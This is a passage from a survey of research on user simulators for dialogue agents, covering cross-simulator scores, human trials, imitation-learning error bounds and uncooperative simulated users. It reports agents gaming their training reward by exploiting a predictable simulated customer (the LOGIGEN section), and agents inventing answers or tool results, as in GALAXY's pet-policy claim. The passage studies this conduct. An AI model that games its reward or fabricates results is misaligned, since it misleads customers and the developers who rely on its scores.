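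A policy can do better with an unfamiliar simulated user than with the one it was trained with. Policies trained with ABUS-S score 0.57 with ABUS-S but 0.74 with ABUS-T, and those trained with GenTUS score 0.53 with GenTUS but 0.68 with ABUS-T. Each group does worse with the other's simulator. The ABUS-S policies score 0.45 with GenTUS, the lowest score for that simulator, and the GenTUS policies score 0.43 with ABUS-S, the lowest score in the table.

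All three sets of policies do best with ABUS-T, which Lin and colleagues consider the easiest user. ABUS-S is harder partly because its language model omits or invents 5.3% of the slots it should mention, compared with 1.7% for ABUS-T's templates, so the system sometimes receives the wrong request. A low score with a simulator can therefore result from faults in the simulator.

By the averaging rule, ABUS-T is the best simulator for training and GenTUS the worst. The trial with people, which had 300 conversations per system, gave the opposite order. The policy trained with GenTUS was the most successful, and its lead over the other two is statistically significant, but the difference between the ABUS-T and ABUS-S policies isn't.

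The simulator scores are averages over all five policies trained with each simulator, while people talked only to the policy that had done best with its own simulator. The GenTUS policy in the trial could have been much better than the other four. The averaging rule could hold only if that policy had a higher row average than the ABUS-T policy in the trial, even though the average for the GenTUS group was nine points lower. That is possible, but Lin and colleagues don't give scores for individual policies. The measures also differ, because people judged for themselves whether the system had fulfilled the goal they were given.

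Two of the three simulators, ABUS-T and ABUS-S, follow the same rules, so the averages count that kind of user twice. Treating them as a single user changes the averages to 0.60, 0.55 and 0.54, which still puts GenTUS last. Even with these caveats, the case shows that a higher row average does not guarantee a better policy for people.

Another comparison involving GenTUS reverses the ranking. Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *ConvLab-3*, a toolkit for building dialogue systems, ran the test with an agenda-based user, GenTUS, and TUS, an earlier learned simulator that produces acts without sentences:

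| Policy trained with | Agenda-based | TUS | GenTUS | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| TUS | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| GenTUS | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The agenda-based policy again does much worse with the other simulators, falling by 22 points with TUS and 37 with GenTUS, but this time GenTUS has the highest average. The different third simulator doesn't fully explain the change. When averaged over only the agenda-based user and GenTUS, the ABUS-T policies scored 0.64 in the earlier study and the GenTUS policies about 0.61. In ConvLab-3, the agenda-based policy scored about 0.75 and the GenTUS policy about 0.76. The ranking evidently depends on the simulators, the rest of the system and how it was trained. Zhu and colleagues report no trial with people, so their table can't show whether the averaging rule works.

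### A larger comparison with people

The best evidence for the rule comes from *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built six simulators for restaurant search. Three chose their actions using an agenda, and three used a model trained on human conversations. Within each group, one simulator took its wording from templates, one from real sentences retrieved from the data, and one from a neural network. The researchers trained a system with each simulator, tested it with all six, and had 100 people try it. In the human tests, a partly solved problem counted as half a success.

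| System trained with | Home score | Average over six simulators | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 0.975 | 0.820 | 0.814 |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 0.900 | 0.935 | 0.906 |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.904 |
| Learned, templates | 0.990 | 0.616 | 0.781 |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 0.935 | 0.573 | 0.823 |
| Learned, generated sentences | 0.770 | 0.461 | 0.607 |

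Ranking the systems by their averages gives nearly the same order as ranking them by people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between home scores and people's ratings is −0.09. The system with the highest home score ranked fifth in people's ratings, and the one people rated best had the second-lowest home score. Six systems are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer choosing among them would have made a much better choice using the averages.

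The individual scores are much less reliable as forecasts. The three systems trained with learned simulators succeeded 20% to 36% of the time with the agenda-based users, but scored between 61% and 82% with people. Shi and colleagues attribute the weakness to a rule in the agenda for asking whether anything else is on offer. The learned simulators seldom ask this, so systems trained with them had little practice at answering. People evidently ran into this problem less often than the agenda-based users, or found ways around it.

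Changing only the simulated user's wording also lowered the score. The system trained with the agenda and templates scored 97.5% when tested with the same simulated user, but 54.0% when the same agenda used retrieved sentences. People, whose wording also varied, had more success with the system trained on the retrieved sentences.

### An unfamiliar user or a harder one?

A policy may do worse with a new simulator because the behaviour is unfamiliar or because the simulator is hard for any policy. As with bAbI+, comparing it with a policy trained on the new behaviour helps to tell which. The cross-simulator table already includes such a policy in the same column.

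*A Generative User Simulator with GPT-based Architecture and Goal State Tracking* (2022) adds a useful comparison. It introduces GUS, a trained simulator based on the language model GPT-2, and tests it against an agenda-based user. The following table sets its results beside the earlier ones, in percent. For Li, Park and colleagues, the last column gives the retrained policy:

| Study | Change of user | Original policy, old user | Original policy, new user | Policy trained for the new user |
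|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreyssig and colleagues | Agenda-based to neural | 99.5 | 45.5 | 96.6 |
| Shi and colleagues | Learned to agenda-based, both with templates | 99.0 | 30.5 | 97.5 |
| Li, Park and colleagues | User 1 to User 2 | 87.9 | 11.1 | 40.5 |
| Lin and colleagues | ABUS-T to GenTUS | 78 | 50 | 53 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Agenda-based to GenTUS | 93 | 56 | 63 |
| *A Generative User Simulator* | Agenda-based to GUS (best runs) | 81.6 | 74.1 | 80.8 |

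In the studies by Kreyssig and Shi, training with the new simulated user removes almost all of the fall in performance, so lack of preparation explains it well. With GenTUS, such training removes only three of the 28 points lost in one study and seven of the 37 in the other. Most of that fall seems to happen because GenTUS is a hard user for these systems.

The last column isn't an upper limit, however. When tested with TUS in ConvLab-3, the policy trained with GenTUS scored 0.86, while the one trained with TUS itself scored 0.79, so training with a particular simulator isn't always the best preparation for it. A different training method might also recover more of the loss with GenTUS.

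The GUS study also measured its system before any practice with simulators, when it had only learned to imitate human conversations. The system already succeeded more often with the agenda-based user (79.1%) than with GUS (73.6%). In the best run, practice with the agenda-based user raised the first figure to 81.6% and left the second almost unchanged at 74.1%. Most of the resulting 7.5-point gap therefore existed before the practice, which barely changed the success rate with GUS and did not lower it.

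## Why does a small change in user behaviour break whole conversations?

Most of the new behaviours in these tests are minor. When a customer mentions the price early or turns down a second restaurant, a system that completed most bookings now completes very few. Four mechanisms can cause this. The training data may contain no example of the right reply. A conversation also requires many replies, and the system can get any of them wrong. A wrong reply can then lead to situations that are new to the system. Reinforcement learning can also produce habits that work with only one simulated user. Most published scores combine the effects of these causes, although each cause needs a different remedy.

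### No example of the right reply

A model that has never seen a customer reject two restaurants might still propose a third if it had learned how the conversation works. Scripted data lets a model score well without learning this. In the restaurant bookings, the system words each kind of message in only one way and asks for missing details in a fixed order, so a model can often identify the next reply from a few words.

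Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, tested how much of a conversation neural dialogue models use. They trained small networks on ordinary conversations, then damaged the history at test time and checked whether the correct reply became harder to predict. They measured this with perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so a perplexity of 1 means certainty. If the damage removes information and perplexity barely rises, the model was making little use of it.

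These are their results for the full restaurant bookings. The transformer is a small version of the design behind current language models, and the recurrent network reads the conversation one word at a time but can look back:

| Damage to the history | Rise in perplexity, transformer | Rise in perplexity, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting perplexity) | (1.07) | (1.06) |
| Words shuffled within every message | 0.00 | 0.25 |
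| All nouns deleted | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Messages shuffled | 0.38 | 41.21 |
| Only the last message kept | 4.06 | 9.14 |

The transformer ignored word order, so it could not distinguish "french oh no spanish" from "spanish oh no french". The memory networks of Bordes and colleagues and Rajendran and colleagues have the same limitation by design, because they represent a message by adding together the numbers for its words. This may partly explain why a memory network still struggled with self-corrections after 100,000 practice conversations.

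The small rise in perplexity after deleting the nouns, from 1.07 to 1.44, is harder to interpret. Perplexity averages over every word of the reply, and most words in these scripts are easy to predict, so a model could get the restaurant's name wrong without much effect on the average. If the whole rise came from one word in ten, the model would be giving each of those words about a twentieth of its previous probability.

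Shuffling the messages strongly affected the recurrent network, which is evidence against the idea that these models only match surface patterns. Sankar and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks may be better at modelling how a conversation develops. But relying on message order could be a weakness if the training script follows only one order and real customers use several. The experiment doesn't show whether it is, because many shuffled conversations make no sense and have no right reply.

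Training data can also be narrow because only a few people wrote it. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied this in three language-understanding datasets of questions and sentence pairs, not conversations. They held back everything by five of the less productive writers, trained BERT on the rest, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. In all five trials on a set of science questions with 84 writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for the unfamiliar writers.

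Geva and colleagues tested whether those writers had simply written harder questions. They held back the examples of one of the most productive writers at a time, then moved between 10% and 30% of them into the training data without changing its size. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the three datasets, so the model had struggled more because the examples were unfamiliar than because they were difficult. In one of these datasets, BERT could also identify the most productive writers from their questions, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91.

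Every customer after launch is a new writer, so a dialogue system trained on examples written by a few people could have the same problem. The problem may have limits, though. In the third dataset, 380 writers produced about 400,000 examples, with the work spread more evenly, and adding a writer's examples to the training data made little difference.

If conversations break because the training data lacks the new behaviour, adding examples of it should fix the problem. On bAbI+, this worked for the word-by-word network but only partly for the memory network.

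### Many chances to go wrong

Suppose each reply is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. A conversation with *n* replies is then entirely correct with probability

$$P=p^n.$$

With complete training data, Rajendran and colleagues' network got 98.5% of replies and 77.1% of conversations right. These scores imply a value for *n*:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.771}{\ln 0.985}\approx 17.$$

The scores suggest about 17 system replies per conversation, close to the average of 18 that Bordes and colleagues report for these bookings. After the deletions, the network got 81.7% of replies right. If errors were independent, 0.817¹⁷, or about 3%, of conversations would be entirely correct. The observed figure was 3.7%.

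Long conversations magnify small differences in per-turn accuracy. With 17 replies, a fall from 98.5% to 97.5% lowers per-dialogue accuracy from 77% to 65%. To get 95% of these conversations entirely right, a system needs to get about 99.7% of its replies right.

The close match for modified-bAbI is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks. If the network had correctly completed 77.1% of the 20 conversations without a deleted behaviour and failed all the others, it would have scored about 1.5%. The observed 3.7% is close to both predictions, so we can't tell from it whether the failures came from many independent errors or from missing coverage.

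A rough count of the wrong replies suggests that missing coverage is the better explanation. At 18 replies per conversation, the network made about 3.3 mistakes in each, compared with 0.3 when the training data was complete. The average test conversation contains 2.3 of the deleted behaviours, so each one adds about 1.3 mistakes. This is consistent with each new behaviour causing errors at one or two specific replies without affecting the rest of the conversation.

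The independence assumption often fails in Bordes and colleagues' results. The table compares their memory network's scores with the predictions of the formula, using the average number of replies in each task:

| Task | Replies correct | Average replies | Conversations correct, predicted | Conversations correct, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full bookings | 96.1% | 18 | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| Listing options | 74.9% | 10 | 5.6% | 2.0% |
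| Giving details | 59.5% | 4 | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| Issuing the call, unfamiliar names | 72.3% | 7 | 10.3% | 0% |

The formula works for full bookings but overestimates how many conversations are entirely correct in the other three tasks, where the same step goes wrong in almost every conversation. When the cuisine and city are unfamiliar, the network makes about two mistakes per conversation, and every conversation has at least one. If the mistakes were instead concentrated in a few conversations, a system with 81.7% of its replies correct could get nearly 82% of conversations entirely right.

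### Mistakes that create unfamiliar situations

The scores above come from replayed conversations, but in a live conversation the system's mistakes become part of the history. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that when a system learns by copying an expert, the total loss from its errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. They tested their remedies on a racing game and Mario Bros.

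Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows. Let ε be the rate at which the system departs from the expert's choice in situations that the expert reaches, and let *T* be the number of turns. If each turn costs between 0 and 1, the total expected cost *J* satisfies

$$J(\text{system})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon.$$

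The square comes from adding up the possible consequences of a first mistake. At each turn, the system has a chance of about ε of making it. In the worst case, the system is then lost and gets every remaining turn wrong. A mistake on the first turn costs *T* turns, a mistake on the second costs *T* − 1, and so on. The expected cost is therefore at most about

$$\varepsilon\,(T+(T-1)+\dots+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

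which is within the bound. With an error rate of 1%, the expected numbers of wrong replies are:

| | 20 turns | 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed, with a correct history before every reply | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Live, if the system never recovers from a mistake | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Upper bound, *T*²ε | 4 | 16 |

Doubling the length of a conversation doubles the number of mistakes in replay but more than triples it in live use. The chance of a perfect 20-turn conversation is 82% in both cases, so this mechanism can't explain the low per-dialogue accuracy on modified-bAbI. It does affect the task success rate, since a customer may put up with one odd reply but will probably not finish a booking after ten.

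The worst case assumes that recovery is impossible. Ross and colleagues also show that the extra loss is at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. Here ε must be the error rate in situations that the system itself reaches. If a good clerk could correct any mistake within two or three turns, *u* is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the conversation's length. Many customers help by repeating or rephrasing a request that the system has misunderstood.

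A system that imitates good clerks may still lack the skill to recover from mistakes, because the clerks' conversations contain few examples of recovery. Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, and add that a change in the user's behaviour can also put the system in an unfamiliar situation, even before it has made a mistake. Their remedy was to have users correct the system's mistakes. Ross and colleagues' bound assumes that the system and the expert face the same users, so an error rate from old conversations guarantees nothing about customers who behave differently.

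Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found a pattern that looks like compounding errors in general-purpose assistants. They trained one assistant with a role-played simulator and another with a trained simulator, then had language models score each assistant's conversations with both simulators out of 100. With the role-played simulator, the first assistant scored 86.8 and the second 87.5, and the gap stayed about the same as conversations got longer. With the trained simulator, which was new to the first assistant, they scored 78.2 and 82.5. Both did worse in later turns, but the first assistant's score fell faster.

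Suh and colleagues compare the growing gap to compounding errors, but missing coverage could also explain it. The role-played simulator opened every conversation with a real user's message and generated the rest. The first assistant was trained on realistic openings but not realistic follow-ups, so later turns would have been less familiar even if it had made no mistakes. A cleaner test would be to start the assistant at a late turn with a good conversation history and check whether the gap disappears.

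There is also a theoretical case against rapid growth with length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitation with logarithmic loss, the usual training method for language models, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the expert's action. They assume that the model is capable of representing the expert's behaviour, that one model handles every turn, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. The expected shortfall in reward is then at most of the order of

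$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{m},$$

where *R* is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and *m* is the number of training conversations. If a completed booking earns one point however long it takes, *R* is 1 and the bound doesn't depend on length. If every turn can earn a point, the bound grows in proportion to length.

This doesn't contradict the earlier bound, which starts from a given error rate and allows for the worst possible consequences, whereas Foster and colleagues start from a given number of training conversations. Their assumption about the expert fits the restaurant script, where the system's replies are fixed, but not human clerks, whose replies vary. For experts whose replies vary, they show that growth with the square of the conversation's length can be unavoidable when every turn earns reward, unless mistakes are recoverable.

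In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall. The results for text generation were similar but less clear. Task length alone therefore does not necessarily make a well-trained imitator fail. However, this work also assumes that the environment stays the same, so it does not show that an imitator can handle a change in the users.

### Habits that suit one simulated user

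Reinforcement learning lets a system practise recovering from its own mistakes, but it also reinforces any behaviour that earns reward from the simulated user, including behaviour that wouldn't work with a person. Wang and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a role-played user agrees with the system's errors. If the reward depends on this user's approval, the policy can learn to win approval without completing the task.

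Checking the database at the end prevents this trick, because a wrong booking is still wrong even if the simulated customer is happy with it. But an agent can still learn to phrase its questions so that the simulated customer gives extra hints or more convenient answers. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for this exploitation in *LOGIGEN*, which generates customer-service tasks together with a database that rejects changes forbidden by the company's rules. The agent earns reward for bringing the database closer to the correct final state.

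Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the language model Qwen-32B, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer at a different temperature for each. Temperature controls how random a language model's word choices are. One copy was trained with a predictable customer, at a temperature of 0.1, and the other with a more varied one, at 1.0. The researchers then tested both copies on τ²-Bench at successive stages of training, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and once with GPT-4.1, which had not been used in training either copy.

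The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward in training and improved faster. Its test scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high, but with GPT-4.1 its score on the retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the varied customer earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

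The fall after the peak is the best evidence of exploitation. Further training made the agent worse with GPT-4.1, the unfamiliar customer, while it continued to do well with the familiar one. If it had merely lacked practice with customers like GPT-4.1, its score should have levelled off. The overfitting that Kreyssig and colleagues saw in their restaurant system was a milder version of the same problem. The collapse in *DEUS* may have a related cause, since the policy had only practised with a user who tolerated its habits.

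However, the learning curves don't show what the agent was doing. It may have found phrasings that drew hints from DeepSeek-V3.2, as Zeng and colleagues suggest, or it may have lost the ability to handle other ways of answering. Comparing its questions before and after the peak would help distinguish the two. The experiment also used only one pair of simulators and no human customers.

The result affects how to interpret LOGIGEN's own headline score. Its main 32-billion-parameter model completed 62.7% of τ²-Bench tasks after imitating about 3,000 successful conversations, and 79.5% after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, so some of the 17-point gain may be specific to that simulator, although training did use the safer temperature of 1.0. GPT-5 scored 80.0% in the same comparison, but with GPT-4.1 as the customer, so the two scores aren't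 directly comparable.

*MIMESIS* (2026) provides evidence that the benefits of training an agent with a simulator can remain when the simulator changes. It introduces a trained simulator that shows 13 realistic patterns of behaviour and stays fixed while the agent learns. Across eight environments, agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar user models. This consistent advantage is hard to explain if the agents had learned only to exploit their own simulator's quirks. Both groups may still have learned to exploit some quirks, because the comparison shows only which group did better.

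## Do agents built on large language models cope with uncooperative users and real people?

Most of the systems that broke down in the earlier tests were small networks trained on a few thousand scripted conversations. Agents built on large language models cope better. Their success rate usually falls by between almost nothing and a third when a simulated user digresses, loses patience or sends half-finished messages. They tend to succeed less often with people playing the customer than with simulated customers, by up to 14 percentage points in the largest study. Both figures are uncertain, because changing the language model that simulates the customer can shift the same agent's score by as much as 27 points.

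### Users who don't know what the system can do

The crowd workers who played the customers in MultiWOZ received goals that the system could fulfil, so they had little reason to ask for anything else. In *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) tested how a system copes when users do. They asked 20 employees of a technology company to talk to GALAXY, one of the best systems on MultiWOZ at the time. Ten received the dataset's own restaurant and hotel goals. The other ten received vaguer goals, which combined part of an ordinary goal with up to two realistic requests that the system couldn't handle, such as for a restaurant that allows dogs.

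With vague goals, 45 of the 49 conversations with GALAXY (92%) had a significant problem. With ordinary goals, which stuck to requests that its training covered, 26 of 50 (52%) did. Participants had five conversations each and didn't get better at avoiding the problems.

The error that increased most was pretending, or answering without the necessary information. When one participant asked whether the restaurant Wagamama was pet-friendly, GALAXY replied yes and offered to book a table, although its database contains nothing about pets. Such replies made up 23.6% of the total with vague goals and 2.4% with ordinary ones. No participant reported them as a problem, because nothing in the conversation showed that they were unfounded, but a real customer would find out at the restaurant.

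Kim and colleagues then gave GPT-4-turbo some of the turns where GALAXY had gone wrong. It avoided most of the errors but still gave an assurance about the pet policy. The researchers attribute this partly to overconfidence and partly to the system's design, since its predefined actions leave little room for unexpected requests. A question about dogs is out of scope for the system, so the study mainly tests whether a system can tell users that it lacks the information to answer. It provides weaker evidence about how systems handle valid but unfamiliar ways of booking a table.

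### Digressions, anger and half-finished messages

A simulated user can be too difficult to be a fair test of an agent. If it never mentions the travel date, for example, no agent could book the trip. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, designed their simulator to avoid this. They split the user's goal into separate pieces of information, and a language model tracks which pieces the user has passed on. If the simulated user tries to leave early, the tracker makes it deliver the rest. Another model stops it from leaving while the agent still has something to do or is waiting for a confirmation. After each conversation, GPT-4o-mini checks that the agent received everything, and the researchers rerun any conversation that fails the check.

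On top of this they add one of four behaviours:

- The user makes three extra requests that the agent's tools don't support, such as a window seat when the train-booking tool has no seat option.
- The user digresses, with questions and opinions drawn from a randomly chosen persona, and complains if the agent ignores them.
- The user becomes abusive, threatens or demands that the agent hurry up. This can happen when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the information but hasn't finished. The probability rises each time, and after the first outburst the user stays hostile.
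- The user sends very short messages ("Book train, 2") or unfinished ones ("I want to res"). The tracker marks whatever was cut off as undelivered, so the user sends it again later.

Shim and colleagues ran five agents four times each on 89 MultiWOZ bookings and 157 τ-bench tasks. These are the success rates in percent, with MultiWOZ before the slash and τ-bench after it. The last row averages the relative losses over all ten pairs of agent and benchmark:

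| Agent | Cooperative user | Unavailable requests | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 / 45.5 | 89.3 / 41.7 | 89.3 / 39.5 | 90.7 / 45.1 | 88.2 / 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 / 12.0 | 16.9 / 10.0 | 9.8 / 6.8 | 26.7 / 8.8 | 14.7 / 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 / 41.4 | 62.4 / 36.8 | 57.3 / 32.3 | 69.4 / 37.6 | 69.9 / 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 / 27.9 | 47.2 / 26.6 | 27.2 / 20.4 | 41.0 / 24.8 | 26.1 / 30.1 |
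| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 / 21.8 | 54.8 / 18.5 | 49.4 / 14.7 | 47.5 / 17.8 | 48.6 / 16.4 |
| Average loss | – | 12% | 29% | 11% | 18% |

Digressions reduce agents' performance the most, although a human clerk would probably find a chatty customer easier than an abusive one. Agents more often end these conversations without booking anything or without making a necessary tool call. GPT-4.1-nano's performance drops the most because it tends to ignore the small talk. The customer then complains, and the complaints use up the 30 steps that the test allows. Some of the drop therefore depends on the customer insisting on an answer and the test having a fixed limit.

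The other behaviours cause different errors. When no tool supports a request, several agents repeatedly fetch the same tool documentation. Qwen3-235B doesn't, but it invents results for tool calls it never made, which is a new form of GALAXY's pretending. All five agents apologise much more to impatient users, and apologies also use up steps. When messages are incomplete, agents invent tool parameters in MultiWOZ, where they have to look up the documentation, but hardly ever in τ-bench, where they have it from the start, so a developer could fix this by supplying the documentation up front, without changing the model.

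GPT-4.1-mini seems to cope well with single uncooperative behaviours, but much less well with pairs of them. On MultiWOZ, digressions alone lower its score by 3.4 points and incomplete messages by 4.5, while the two together lower it by 16.6. On τ-bench, impatience lowers its score by 0.4 points and digressions by 6.0, but together they lower it by 11.7. Real customers who are annoyed may well also type carelessly and wander off the subject, so testing one behaviour at a time probably underestimates how hard they are to serve.

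The size of the loss also depends on how the simulator produces the behaviour. When Shim and colleagues only told a language model to digress and write incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini lost 5.9 points on MultiWOZ, about a third as much as with their more elaborate simulator. Nine people who compared conversations from the two simulators preferred the elaborate one about 70% of the time, but they did not compare either with real customers. As in the earlier tests with added behaviour, these losses do not predict performance in ordinary use.

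### Emotional users and more recent agents

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) makes simulated users more impatient, incoherent or sceptical by adjusting the internal activity of the model that plays them, and reports sharp drops in agents' performance. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tests newer agents on 580 tasks across ten domains, including banking, travel and telehealth. Each simulated customer has one of 22 emotions, such as dread, bitterness or relief, along with a level of politeness, urgency and trust. A customer who has had enough can end the conversation, and the agent then fails the task.

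GLM-5.3 had the best result, 78.6%, when the related model GLM-5.2 played the customer. With Qwen3-235B as the customer, GLM-5.3 scored 51.9%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 55.9%. Consistency varied even more. GLM-5.3 completed 66.5% of the tasks in all three attempts when GLM-5.2 was the customer, but 31.7% when Qwen3-235B was. In the telephone-support tasks, those figures were 40.0% and 2.9%.

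GLM-5.2 is probably an easier customer. Agents might also have an advantage when a closely related model plays the customer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a small Qwen agent that Singh and colleagues had trained also gained 17 points from the same change. They looked for simulated customers who contradicted their instructions, and confirmed such errors in about 1% of failed conversations. That check wouldn't catch a customer who follows the instructions but gives up too easily.

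The main results show how often agents succeed with emotional customers, but include no scores for the same tasks with a calm customer, so they don't show how much the emotion reduces success. The test also omits models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In every group of models, sympathetic replies were associated with more follow-up questions, which matches the earlier work on apologies. Sympathy can therefore backfire with a customer who is already annoyed at being asked questions.

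### The same agent with a different simulated customer

An agent's success rate can also depend on which model simulates the customer, even when the simulator isn't told to be difficult. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that simulated the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tested two agents with different simulators could easily mistake a nine-point gap like this for a difference between the agents.

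In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) found a larger spread with a much newer agent, GPT-5.5, on 375 tasks. Its average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulated customers. Half of that range comes from one customer, GPT-5.4-mini, without which the lowest score is 72.0%. Each task was run only once per customer, so some of the remaining difference may be chance.

They also checked whether each simulated customer had followed its instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a list of criteria for the customer from each task's private instructions, and later marked the conversations against them. The customer breached at least one criterion in 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded. The most common breach was volunteering information too early. In one telephone-support task, the customer opened with a name and phone number, although its instructions were to wait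 until the agent asked.

Early disclosure hardly affects the success rate. The rate was about four points lower on average when it occurred, but the median effect across pairings of customer and domain was slightly positive. Early disclosure does reduce the agent's work, by about one tool call in successful conversations. The success rate fell much more, by 52 points, when the customer abandoned or changed the goal.

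These criteria measure whether a simulator follows instructions, not whether it behaves like a real customer, who might give a name and phone number straight away. The same model wrote and applied the criteria, and only one person audited a sample. A separate mechanical check found 54 telephone-support conversations where the simulated customer hadn't carried out a required action, such as changing a phone setting. In 23 of them, the model had passed the customer on every criterion.

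### The τ-bench tasks with 451 people

To compare simulated customers with people, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 participants in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research volunteers. Three separate groups each worked through all 165 τ-bench tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Each participant read a customer's instructions, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

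One study compared people and language models acting as customers on four aspects of behaviour, including communication style and how they release information. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and a polite expression in 15.3%, compared with 49.0%. The models also tended to put more information into their opening messages. In one task, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" when asked for a name and postcode, and took eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and needed three turns.

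The researchers also looked at how customers handle uncertainty. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people did, while UserLM-8B, a trained simulator, hardly hedged. Finally, they compared reactions to mistakes. People were more accusatory, whereas GPT-4o more often suggested another way forward (in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% of people's). This comparison is the weakest because it counts certain words in all of a customer's messages, not only those that follow a mistake.

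For each measure, the similarity between a simulator's value *M* and the human value *H* is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

A simulator scores 100 on a measure when its value is identical to people's. GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness and about 7 for its share of short messages. Zhou and colleagues average these scores within each of four aspects, then combine the four averages with two other scores, one for how well the simulator reproduces the agent's success rate and one for how closely its survey answers match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the combined index, while comparing one group of participants with the others gave 92.7. Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

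The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. Most of the general-purpose models gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8%. The four models with special training in simulating users or writing like people all gave it a lower one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble with following complicated instructions, and their low scores on the index support that reading. A simulated customer who forgets half the order is difficult in a way that reveals little about the agent. (Among older systems, people did have the most success with the policy trained on GenTUS, but practising with a simulator and being graded by one are separate uses.)

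An obvious remedy is to tell the model to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings, which told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tried it on 50 tasks:

| Measure | People | Ordinary prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite expression | 11% | 44% | 28% |
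| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages suggesting another approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Combined index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and the release of information moved closer to the human figures, but most other measures moved further away, and the index fell. The customer expressed less emotion after being told to show frustration. This was one prompt for one model, so another might work better, but a developer can't assume that asking for realism will produce it.

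### Success according to the database and according to the user

Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded, and their answers often differed from the result of τ-bench's automatic database check. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and the agent overall were nearly the same whether or not the conversation had passed.

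Correct refusals can explain some of the disagreement between the program and the participants. When the rules forbid what the customer wants, such as a refund, an agent passes if it says so and changes nothing, but the customer leaves without getting it. The survey included an answer option for this case, and the program had passed 81% of the conversations where participants chose it.

The conversations that the program marked as failures but the participants liked are harder to interpret. The agent may have found another solution that served the customer equally well, or the expected answer may have been wrong, as it is for some τ-bench tasks. The participant may also have missed a mistake. None of Kim and colleagues' participants noticed when GALAXY made things up, and a customer who is told that an exchange has gone through has little reason to doubt it. Zhou and colleagues attribute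 the disagreement to flaws in the automatic score, but participants' mistakes could equally explain it. Someone would have to read the failed conversations alongside the database to tell how much is due to each.

Asking a language model to fill in the survey doesn't help. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 rated the agent far higher on how human it seemed, somewhat higher on overall performance, and slightly lower on whether it had finished the task.

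### Hard tasks, moderate tasks and different speakers

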